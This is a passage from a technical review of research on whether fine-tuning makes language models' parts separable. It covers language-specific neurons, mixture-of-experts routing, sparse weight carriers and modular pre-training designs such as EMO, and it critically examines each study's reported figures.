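In an early comparison, *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) looked for a subnetwork of mBERT for each of up to 11 languages on three tasks: guessing hidden words, finding names and sentence inference. They fine-tuned the model, removed the 10% of weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their pre-trained values and repeated this until half the weights were gone.

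The overlap between different languages was above the 33% expected by chance, but below the 92% to 99% overlap between repeated searches for the same language and task. The overlap between languages was highest for finding names and lowest for guessing hidden words, which requires the vocabulary of a particular language.

The team then trained each language's subnetwork on examples in the other languages. For sentence inference, the English and French subnetworks worked about as well for every other language as that language's own subnetwork did. For finding names, no subnetwork fully matched another language's own, despite the high overlap. When the team removed 80% of the weights instead of half, the subnetworks transferred much worse, so how separate the languages look depends partly on how much of the network the researchers keep.

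The search method may account for some of the overlap. Every search starts from the same pre-trained weights, and fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly, so the smallest weights tend to be the same ones in any language. Pruning mBERT without fine-tuning would show how much overlap the shared starting weights produce.

### How researchers pick language neurons

Many recent studies look for neurons instead, using a measure from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It is called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron n and language k, they measured p(n, k), the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They then calculated

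p′(n, k) = p(n, k) / Σ p(n, j)

LAPE(n) = − Σ p′(n, k) log p′(n, k)

The first sum runs over all languages j, and the second over all languages k. LAPE is low if a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages, and highest if it is equally active in all of them. The table shows four invented neurons.

| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.72 |
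| B | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.96 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| D | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Neuron D has the lowest score only because it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues excluded such neurons by requiring an activation probability above a threshold (0.515 for the largest Llama 2 model) in at least one language. They then took the remaining neurons with the lowest scores, about 1% of the total, and assigned each to every language in which it passed the threshold. If A and B both had low enough scores, A would count as a Chinese neuron and B as both Chinese and Japanese.

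"Language-specific" neurons can belong to several languages. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method selected about 23,000 neurons, but the totals for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so each neuron belonged to 1.5 languages on average. English had only 836, while every other language had about 5,000 or more. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found fewer of these neurons for English than for any other language in each of its models. A language can therefore have few neurons of its own because the model handles it well with shared ones.

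*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes neurons that are highly active in exactly one language from neurons that several languages share. Mathematics models had fewer single-language neurons and more shared ones after training that rewarded answers in other languages for agreeing with the English ones. That training was preference optimization, so the result doesn't show what supervised fine-tuning would do.

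### Switching off language neurons

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less accurately. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Language of the answers | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most damaging other set off |
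|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Each language always depended most on its own neurons. But switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as switching off the French ones did, so this test barely separates the two languages. Chinese and Japanese are more distinct, although they share about a quarter of their neurons.

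Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system more than to a language. In one example, the model without its Simplified Chinese neurons answered a question about Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English instead of Simplified Chinese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, suggests that script matters too.

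Tang and colleagues mainly used models without instruction tuning, so pre-training alone can produce language neurons. They also tested whether supervised fine-tuning changes different parameters for each language. They instruction-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 for each language, using 52,000 examples per language, then selected the parameters whose rates of change differed most between languages. Setting these parameters to zero produced no clear pattern of damage by language.

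This is evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning stores each language in its own set of parameters. It isn't conclusive, because setting the parameters to zero removed the effects of both pre-training and fine-tuning.

### Active neurons and necessary neurons

A neuron can be active mostly in Vietnamese without being necessary for Vietnamese. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested this on the base version of Llama 2 7B, with one multiple-choice test each for English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Switching off the neurons that LAPE selected changed no score by more than 1.2 percentage points. Vietnamese accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.3% when they switched off the Vietnamese neurons.

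Their own method, CRANE, starts from the model's output and works backward, dividing the credit for it among the neurons that contributed. This gives each neuron a relevance R for every example. For each language, they then calculated how concentrated that relevance is:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

μ is the neuron's mean relevance and σ is its standard deviation. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on one example out of 100 and 0 on the others, its kurtosis is about 98. If it has a relevance of 1 on half the examples, its kurtosis is 1. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, so it favors neurons that matter greatly in a few cases over neurons that matter steadily.

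Switching off the Vietnamese neurons that CRANE selected lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. But switching off the selected neurons also lowered English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2% and Chinese accuracy from 34.7% to 28.2%, so they were important for the tests in all three languages.

These losses are large, given that guessing would get 25% right. English lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and Chinese lost about two-thirds. Le and Li describe performance in the other languages as substantially preserved, which is too generous. The result for the Chinese neurons is weaker still. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 3.1 points in Chinese.

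The choice of test explains part of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues. To predict or write Vietnamese text, a model needs Vietnamese words at every step, while on a multiple-choice test it only has to pick one answer. But Le and Li also had a model rate open-ended answers, and switching off the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese did not lower those ratings either. Le and Li studied a much smaller model than Tang and colleagues did and selected neurons by comparing three languages instead of seven, and LAPE scores depend on which languages are compared.

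### The same neurons after chat tuning

Le and Li then switched off the same neurons in Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta made from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This gives a rare comparison of how separable a model is by language before and after tuning.

| CRANE neurons switched off | Test language | Loss in base model (points) | Loss in chat model (points) |
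|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| | Chinese | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| | Vietnamese | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | English | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| | Chinese | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| | Vietnamese | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | English | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| | Chinese | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| | Vietnamese | 14.9 | 12.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons look more separable after tuning. Switching them off still lowered Vietnamese performance by 12 points, but the damage to the other languages fell by two-thirds or more. The English neurons look less separable, since switching them off now hurt Vietnamese more than twice as much as English.

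Across all three sets, the average loss fell from 9.1 to 5.1 points in a set's own language and from 6.5 to 2.9 points in the other languages. The gap was 2.7 points before tuning and 2.2 after, so there is no overall sign of greater separation. Because the team selected the neurons in the base model, the chat model might have language neurons that this test missed.

### Tuning only the language neurons

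If a language depends on particular neurons, training only those neurons might improve the model in that language without disturbing the rest of it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on 100,000 English examples of sentence inference and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. In the feed-forward blocks, they let LoRA change only the language neurons.

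In Llama 3.1, training the target language's neurons gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary training: 80.1% versus 80.5% in Vietnamese, 74.9% versus 75.0% in Hindi, and 69.8% versus 70.0% in Urdu. Training random neurons gave similar results. The attention layers could also change in every run, so this supervised fine-tuning was only partly sparse. Those layers may have learned the task on their own, in which case the choice of neurons would have had little effect on accuracy.

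Mondal and colleagues also found that two methods for identifying language neurons, LAPE and one based on unusually high activations, selected largely different neurons. A study's conclusions about "the Vietnamese neurons" may therefore hold only for the method used to select them.

They conclude that setting language neurons to zero raises perplexity but does little harm to task performance. Their sentence-inference test supports this, with losses in Llama 3.1 of between 0.6 and 1.5 points. But in their question-answering test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. The answers in that test are phrases in the target language instead of one of three labels, which again suggests that language neurons matter most when the wording counts.

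*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* reports much better results from training language neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse 8B with 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. For each language, they chose neurons with LAPE and trained only the weights attached to them, which make up 0.2% to 1% of the model. They trained on up to 100 million tokens of raw text, so the fine-tuning was sparse but not supervised.

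The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on tests in the 12 languages and on general tests in English.

| Parameters trained | Target languages | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Language neurons | 33.0 | 63.0 |
| Equally many random neurons | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| All parameters | 11.9 | 25.5 |

Fine-tuning the language neurons gave the largest gain, with almost no loss of general ability. Fine-tuning random neurons is a better baseline than full fine-tuning, which is a poor one because it badly damaged the model, even in the languages it was training on.

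Training random neurons improved translation nearly as much as training the language neurons. On one test of translation into English, the score rose from 28.8 to 31.0 with random neurons and to 31.4 with language neurons. The difference was much larger in reading comprehension, where training random neurons lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 59.8%, while training language neurons raised it slightly to 66.8%. Choosing the language neurons therefore seems to help more by avoiding damage to other abilities than by helping the model learn the language.

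That would fit the idea that these neurons are partly separate from the rest of the model. But the language neurons were mostly in the upper layers, whereas the team spread the random ones evenly across the layers. Training might do less damage in the upper layers, whichever neurons it updates. Random neurons from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

Two differences in training probably explain why this method worked and Mondal and colleagues' method did not. Gurgurov and colleagues trained each language's neurons on text in that language, while Mondal and colleagues trained Vietnamese neurons on English examples. Gurgurov and colleagues also chose languages in which the models had more to learn. The starting model mattered too. Maltese improved by 21.5 points in Aya Expanse and 17.7 in Mistral Nemo, while Slovenian got 2.4 points worse in Mistral Nemo.

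Training the language neurons also made the internal representations of translated sentences more alike than training random neurons did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.905 compared with 0.877. Sparse fine-tuning thus improved performance in individual languages while making their representations more similar, much as it increased sharing in the influence-score experiment by Choenni and colleagues. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test whether the neurons became more necessary for their own language or less necessary for others.

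### Training mathematics and a language separately

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to keep a language separate from a skill. They wanted models to solve math problems in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, but their math examples were all in English, and the data they had in the target languages was general instructions.

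Earlier research suggested that the first and last layers matter most for handling languages and the middle layers for mathematics. The team therefore divided the parameters between the two and compared three methods:

- Train two full copies of the model, one on each dataset, then combine the middle layers of the mathematics copy with the outer layers of the language copy. This is called layer-swapping.
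- Do the same, but freeze the layers that each copy will not contribute.
- Train one model on alternating batches from the two datasets, with each dataset updating only its own layers.

The table shows average accuracy on math problems in the three languages, across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 19.0% |
| Full fine-tuning on the mixed data | 20.4% |
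| Two partly frozen copies, combined | 20.4% |
| One model, alternating batches | 21.0% |
| Two full copies, combined | 21.5% |

Layer-swapping beat alternating batches by 0.5 points and mixed data by 1.1 points. Its largest gain over the untrained models was 3.2 points, in Swahili. The paper reports small but statistically significant differences between the methods. The team also tried three ways of dividing the parameters and usually reported the best, an advantage the mixed-data run did not have.

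To find out why freezing did not help, Bandarkar and Peng trained the models on English mathematics and tested them in English. They either froze some parameters before training or reset them to their starting values afterwards.

| Parameters kept at their starting values | Frozen in advance | Restored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
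| First 6 and last 2 layers, plus all other attention blocks | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Middle layers | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| None | 80.1% | 80.1% |

Restoring parameters matched freezing them or beat it by up to 0.7 points. The team suggests that even updates that are later discarded can help training find better values for the parameters that are kept. If this holds more widely, a developer who wants a small, separate weight change may do better to run full fine-tuning and trim the result than to impose a mask from the start.

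Layer-swapping worked with layers from separate training runs, which is good evidence of composability. It is weaker evidence of separability, because the experiment did not test whether the middle layers, which were nearly enough to learn the mathematics when trained alone, are also necessary for Swahili.

A second supervised study supports the distinction between knowledge and output language. In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) fine-tuned four models on the same factual questions, separately in each of seven languages. For an average pair of languages, about 60% of the questions answered correctly in at least one language were answered correctly in both. If accuracy were 42% in each language and the errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 27%, though some questions are easier in every language, which would also raise the overlap.

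The weight changes were largest in the later layers. In three of the four models, the feed-forward blocks in those layers changed much more with tuning in the other languages than in English. The team then took a model tuned on English questions and trained only its final layers on French ones. It became about as accurate in French, and as likely to answer in French, as a model fully tuned on French. Training the final layers was therefore enough to change the output language, and much of the knowledge seems to be shared across the languages.

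### Experts after multilingual training

Mixture-of-experts models could give each language its own experts. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) expected further training on many languages to make a model's experts more language-specific. They trained OLMoE, a mostly English model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer, on 35 billion tokens in English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. This was continued pre-training, not supervised fine-tuning, with no parameters frozen.

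For each language and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities into a distribution q over the experts. The entropy H(q) shows how widely a language spreads over the experts. To compare two languages, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(q₁, q₂) = H((q₁ + q₂) / 2) − (H(q₁) + H(q₂)) / 2

Suppose a layer has only four experts. The table shows why both measures are necessary.

| Language 1 uses | Language 2 uses | Entropy of each | Divergence |
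|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 equally | Experts 1 and 2 equally | 0.69 | 0 |
| Experts 1 and 2 equally | Experts 3 and 4 equally | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All four equally | All four equally | 1.39 | 0 |

Only the second row describes separate experts for separate languages. Before the additional training, OLMoE resembled the first row for languages other than English. It processed them with a fairly small group of experts, which those languages largely shared with each other but not with English.

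The training spread these languages over more experts, especially in the early and middle layers, which moved them towards the third row. Divergence between languages fell slightly in the first, stayed about the same in the middle and rose mainly in the last few layers. So further training on many languages increased specialization mainly near the output.

Languages that shared more tokens had more similar routing in the final layer, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence. Language family was a much weaker predictor of routing similarity. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and used similar experts. English and Dutch are closely related but share about 9% of their tokens, and they used different experts. This supports Armstrong and colleagues' view that separation follows the tokens in the training data.

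Khandelwal and colleagues then adapted the model to six more languages by training it further on raw text in each. They updated only the routers and selected experts in the last two layers. To adapt it to Catalan, for example, they chose the experts whose use was most distinctive of Spanish. The table shows how often the adapted models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

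| What the team trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Random experts | 73.8% |
| Experts of the related language | 78.7% |
| A larger set of that language's experts | 77.7% |
| Experts of the related language and shared experts | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Choosing the related language's experts worked better than choosing experts at random, so the routing reflects something useful. But most of the improvement came from adding five experts per layer that all languages used heavily. Much of what a model needs for a new language is therefore in shared experts, or is at least easiest to train there, since those experts also process more of the text.

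This experiment used a weak definition of "language-specific." An expert qualified if the share of tokens it processed was at least one percentage point higher in one language than in any other. For example, an expert that processed 15% of Spanish tokens and 13.5% of Czech tokens, its next-highest share, would qualify.

### Early layers or only the last ones

These studies all found that languages separate in the last layers, but their results differ for the first layers. In the largest Llama 2 model, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same U-shaped pattern for experts that serve only one language. Khandelwal and colleagues instead found that routing differed least between languages in the first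 layer.

The additional training can't explain much of this difference, because it lowered divergence in the first layer only slightly. The counting method could explain some of it, since a layer with a few exclusive experts can still have similar routing on average. But *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also found more divergent routing in early layers for unrelated languages. The remaining difference may come from the models or the choice of languages.

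Armstrong and colleagues suggested instruction tuning as another possible cause of the scarcity of language neurons in the early layers of their tuned models. But Gurgurov and colleagues found most of their language neurons in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B before they trained it. If they used the base version, as the model's name suggests, language neurons can be scarce in the early layers without instruction tuning. Running LAPE on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, with the same languages, would show whether tuning removes them.

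## Can training be designed to produce separable parts?

Training can make a network's parts more separable, but the result depends on what the training constrains. Lin and colleagues confined a fine-tuned behavior to a small subnetwork by retraining the weights. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) penalized connections between groups of neurons. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) built modularity into pre-training by making each document use a limited pool of experts.

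| Design | What it constrains | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse carrier (Lin and colleagues) | Which weights may differ from the base model | Removing the carrier restores the base model | A second training run, and much of the behavior when the behavior is a writing style |
| Cluster penalty (Golechha and colleagues) | The strength of connections between clusters | Nothing strictly, though most of these connections become very weak | Worse performance in one language model |
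| EMO (Wang and colleagues) | Which experts a document may use | In training, all tokens in a document share one pool | 0.8 to 1.9 points on four of five tests |

### Compressing a behavior into a carrier

A carrier is a small subnetwork that contains every weight change from fine-tuning. As in grafting, a mask selects which changes to keep. Here each row and column of a weight matrix has a gate, and a weight change is kept only if its row and column gates are both open. If 20% of the row gates and 20% of the column gates are open, 4% of the changes in that matrix are kept.

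Lin and colleagues start with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In a second run, they train the gates and the weight changes together, looking for

the smallest Σ σ(θᵢ) such that L(task) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the score of gate i, which is open if the score is positive. The sigmoid σ provides a smooth substitute for counting open gates, and ε is a budget for the loss on the fine-tuning task. In practice, each training step reduces

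L(task) + λ Σ σ(θᵢ)

and the program keeps adjusting λ, the pressure to close gates. Suppose the loss is 0.50 after a warm-up period and the budget allows an increase of 30%, to 0.65. At a loss of 0.52, which is 20% under budget, λ grows by about 2% per step and more gates close. At a loss of 0.78, which is 20% over, λ shrinks by about 2% per step, so training can concentrate on recovering the behavior.

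The team taught four models three behaviors, each with 5,000 examples: answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests, and writing like Shakespeare. The team scored the first two behaviors as percentages and had another language model rate the style from 0 to 5.

| Behavior | Model | Sparsity | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | With carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Qwen3-0.6B | 78% | 0% | 100% | 97.5% |
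| | DeepSeek-8B | 73% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| | Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 38% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusals | Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 32% | 94% | 88.5% |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 81% | 47.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 59% | 25.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 84% | 76.5% | 99% | 98% |
| Shakespeare | Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 55% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 |
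| | Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 30% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The paper does not specify whether sparsity is the share of closed gates or the share of discarded weight changes. The objective counts gates. If the reported percentages also refer to gates, a sparsity of 81% could leave as little as 3.5% of the weight changes, because each change needs two open gates.

The carriers kept almost all of the fixed response and 91% to 97% of the increase in refusals, but only 28% to 66% of the increase in style. Lin and colleagues conclude that style is spread more widely through the network. Qwen3-0.6B supports this conclusion, because its main runs for refusals and style had the same loss budget of 1% and reached 74% sparsity for refusals but 41% for style. Most of the other comparisons can't establish it, because the style runs had a budget of 1% while most of the others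 had 30% or more, and a looser budget lets more gates close. For refusals in Qwen3-0.6B, raising the budget from 0.05% to 10% increased sparsity from 72% to 91%.

The style results also show a weakness in the guarantee. A model can stay close to its loss budget and still lose much of the behavior the developer wanted.

For refusals in DeepSeek-8B, training the weights and gates together gave 81% sparsity, compared with 28% to 34% for training the gates alone. The refusal rate was slightly lower, at 96.5% compared with 98% to 99%. This comparison covers only one model and one behavior, but it suggests that the remaining weight changes can take over from the ones that training removes, so one cannot infer from the carrier's location where ordinary fine-tuning had stored the behavior.

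Carriers may also reduce side effects. Ordinary refusal training lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.8% to 50.1%, while refusal training with a carrier lowered it only to 57.0%. Concentrating a behavior in a carrier also made the behavior easier to reverse.

### Is a carrier necessary for the behavior?

Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as "necessary" for the behavior "by construction". Removing it restores the base model, so whatever fine-tuning added must disappear. Removing the full weight change after ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect, so that change is necessary too. The design is useful because it makes the necessary part smaller.

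The unchanged base weights also contribute to everything the model does. Vicuna-7B refused 76.5% of harmful requests before tuning and 98% with the carrier, so the carrier accounts for 21.5 percentage points. It accounts for more of the "I don't know" behavior, because no model gave that answer before tuning, but it still relies on the base model's ability to read a prompt and write a sentence. The carrier is necessary for the change in behavior, which may be much smaller than the whole behavior.

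The guarantee also does not apply to each part of the carrier, so some open gates could be redundant, although the pressure to close gates makes this less likely. Another run might produce a carrier in a different part of the model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can succeed when it updates only a random, sparse subset of a model's parameters, though that result may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

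Each model in these experiments learned only one new behavior. Testing for a double dissociation would require putting two carriers in one model, then removing each in turn to see whether the other behavior survives.

### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha and colleagues acted on the wiring instead. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k equal clusters and measured

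C = Σ (weights within clusters)² / Σ (all weights)²

If two weights within clusters are 0.9 and two between clusters are 0.3, C is 1.62 / 1.80 = 0.90. With no clustering, C is about 1/k. Training then minimizes

L(θ) − λC

which rewards the network for weakening connections between clusters. The researchers usually chose the clusters arbitrarily, as neighboring blocks of neurons, and let training reorganize the network around them.

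Before fine-tuning, Pythia-70M, a small language model, had a C of 0.24 with four clusters, about what chance would give. Just two epochs of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with the penalty raised C to 0.97. This shows that fine-tuning can reorganize a network's connections if the loss rewards it, although the fine-tuning here was neither supervised nor sparse.

The penalty also made circuits smaller in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To find each circuit, the team removed connections until only those needed to recognize a given class remained. Without the penalty, these circuits contained 61% more parameters on average. By the team's count, the penalized connections make up only 0.37% of the network, but four equal clusters in a layer with 64 neurons on each side would have 3,072 connections between them, or 1.1% of the network. Even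 that is too few to explain the difference in circuit size, so the penalty must have changed how the rest of the network is organized.

However, the penalty did not obviously make the clusters specialize. In the penalized image classifier, one cluster looked like a module because it could recognize trucks on its own, and switching it off made the network fail on trucks. But blocks of neurons in the classifier without the penalty also specialized by class. In a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized by type of question with or without the penalty, and the penalized version performed worse.

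Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail. But Rossigneux and Haroun got a similar result in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), where they used a clustering penalty as a baseline for larger images. The penalty lowered accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

A different penalty has worked better in small networks. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on several rule-based tasks with a penalty that encourages sparsity without defining clusters. Compact subnetworks formed, mainly in the deeper layers. Keeping only one subnetwork preserved its function but reduced performance on other tasks. The penalty may have worked better because it did not set the boundaries between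 subnetworks in advance, but the tasks and networks also differed.

### Building modularity into pre-training

EMO is a mixture-of-experts model trained with a constraint on which experts work together. It has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, eight of which process each token. One expert is always active, and a router selects the others. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router can select any expert for any token. During EMO's pre-training, the router averages its scores for each expert over a whole document, and for every token in that document it selects only from the d experts with the highest averages.

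Suppose a document has three tokens, the model has four experts, and the pool contains two.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 3. The third token would normally go to expert 2, but expert 2 is outside the pool, so the token's best option is expert 3. Tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so over many documents this encourages groups of experts to form around subjects without the developers having to label them. The developers vary the pool size d from document to document because a model trained with a single pool size worked poorly with other sizes.

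Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or health, and tested the reduced model on that subject.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

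The standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a loss of 15 points would bring it close to the 25% expected from guessing. One validation prompt with worked examples was enough to find a good group of experts for EMO, but small groups from the standard model still performed poorly when chosen with a more elaborate method.

Groups of experts in EMO correspond to subjects such as health, politics and film reviews, while those in the standard model correspond to features of the wording, such as prepositions and proper names. This may explain why no small group of experts in the standard model is enough to handle a subject, since a mathematics question, for example, contains many kinds of words.

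The researchers describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU but lower on the other four benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it scored 12.0% and the standard model scored 13.9%. Small groups of experts were also less useful for general questions. In an earlier version trained on 130 billion tokens, they did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous category than equally small models trained from scratch. The researchers left that category out of their averages because it does not represent a specific subject.

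These tests show that a group of experts is nearly sufficient for a subject when the attention layers and the permanent expert stay in place. They don't show that the group is necessary, which would require switching it off in the full model. There is also some evidence of composability. When the team fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back, the full model improved but did not do as well as the group on its own.

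### Training parts to work alone

EMO's experts can probably work in small groups because they did so during training. Rossigneux and Haroun tested this idea more directly in image classifiers. They divided a layer into blocks of neurons and, for each image, switched off all but the block with the strongest response. Their loss rewarded a clear choice of block for each image and balanced use of the blocks across images. The blocks specialized in related classes, such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

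In a comparison network with the same rewards, every block stayed active during training. The blocks still specialized, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone. So specialization doesn't guarantee separability, even when training directly encourages specialization.

Developers can make part of a network removable by training the rest to work without it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. Within the layers, Spanish examples could update only these reserved parts. The model ran with the reserved parts switched off for a quarter of the English examples, so the rest learned to handle English without them. Setting the reserved parts to zero after training removed much of the model's Spanish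 and left its English mostly intact.

The team also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving parts of it for biology. This slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. After the team removed those parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen articles on biology or related sciences needed the same amount, while a model whose biology knowledge the team had suppressed after training needed only 13 million. This is strong evidence that most of the biology knowledge was in the reserved parts, although the model was small and the team imposed the separation during pre-training.

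### What the designs imply about ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning imposes none of these constraints, so nothing in the training pushes a part to work alone or the rest of the network to work without it. The finding that the penalty on weight changes restored small regions for single tasks is consistent with this explanation.

Results from mixture-of-experts models suggest that building a network from separate blocks is not enough to produce separable parts without a suitable constraint. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested six families of languages and skills in the model Command A+. Under its stricter rule, only Arabic had a separable group of experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found no clear match between tasks and experts after training with the usual loss, but found a clear match after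 adding a loss that assigns tasks to experts. Accuracy was similar in both cases.

Unconstrained training can still localize a feature. Nguyen and colleagues proved this for a simplified attention model that learns two tasks. A feature U is irrelevant to the first task, while the second requires the model to multiply it by 2. If the model multiplies U by w, its squared error is w² on the first task and (2 − w)² on the second, so the best compromise is w = 1, with an error of 1 on each. Gradient descent puts this conflicting feature into a particular head. If that head contains nothing else, removing it lowers the error on the first task to 0 and raises the error on the second to 4. But the proof assumes that training starts from small random weights, which is not true of fine-tuning.

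The EMO experiments include two tests that are closer to fine-tuning. In the first, small groups of experts from the standard model were still not competitive with EMO's after supervised fine-tuning on examples from a subject. In the second, the team took the standard model after a trillion tokens of training and applied the document constraint for a final 50 billion. The table shows accuracy on MMLU without further fine-tuning.

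| Experts kept | Constraint throughout | Constraint only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

With 32 experts, the model with the late constraint lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. A short period of constrained training brought much of the benefit, so modularity does not have to come entirely from early training. But 50 billion tokens is still far more than most supervised fine-tuning runs use.

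*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) applies a softer constraint to models without experts, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It compares the gradients from different subjects for each group of parameters. If the gradients point in similar directions, the group becomes mostly shared. If one subject's gradient is large and unlike the others, the group learns mainly from that subject. The method resembles sparse fine-tuning with adjustable masks, but it requires a subject label for every training example. On artificial tasks, it was more accurate than the alternatives the team tested, and its modules were identifiable.

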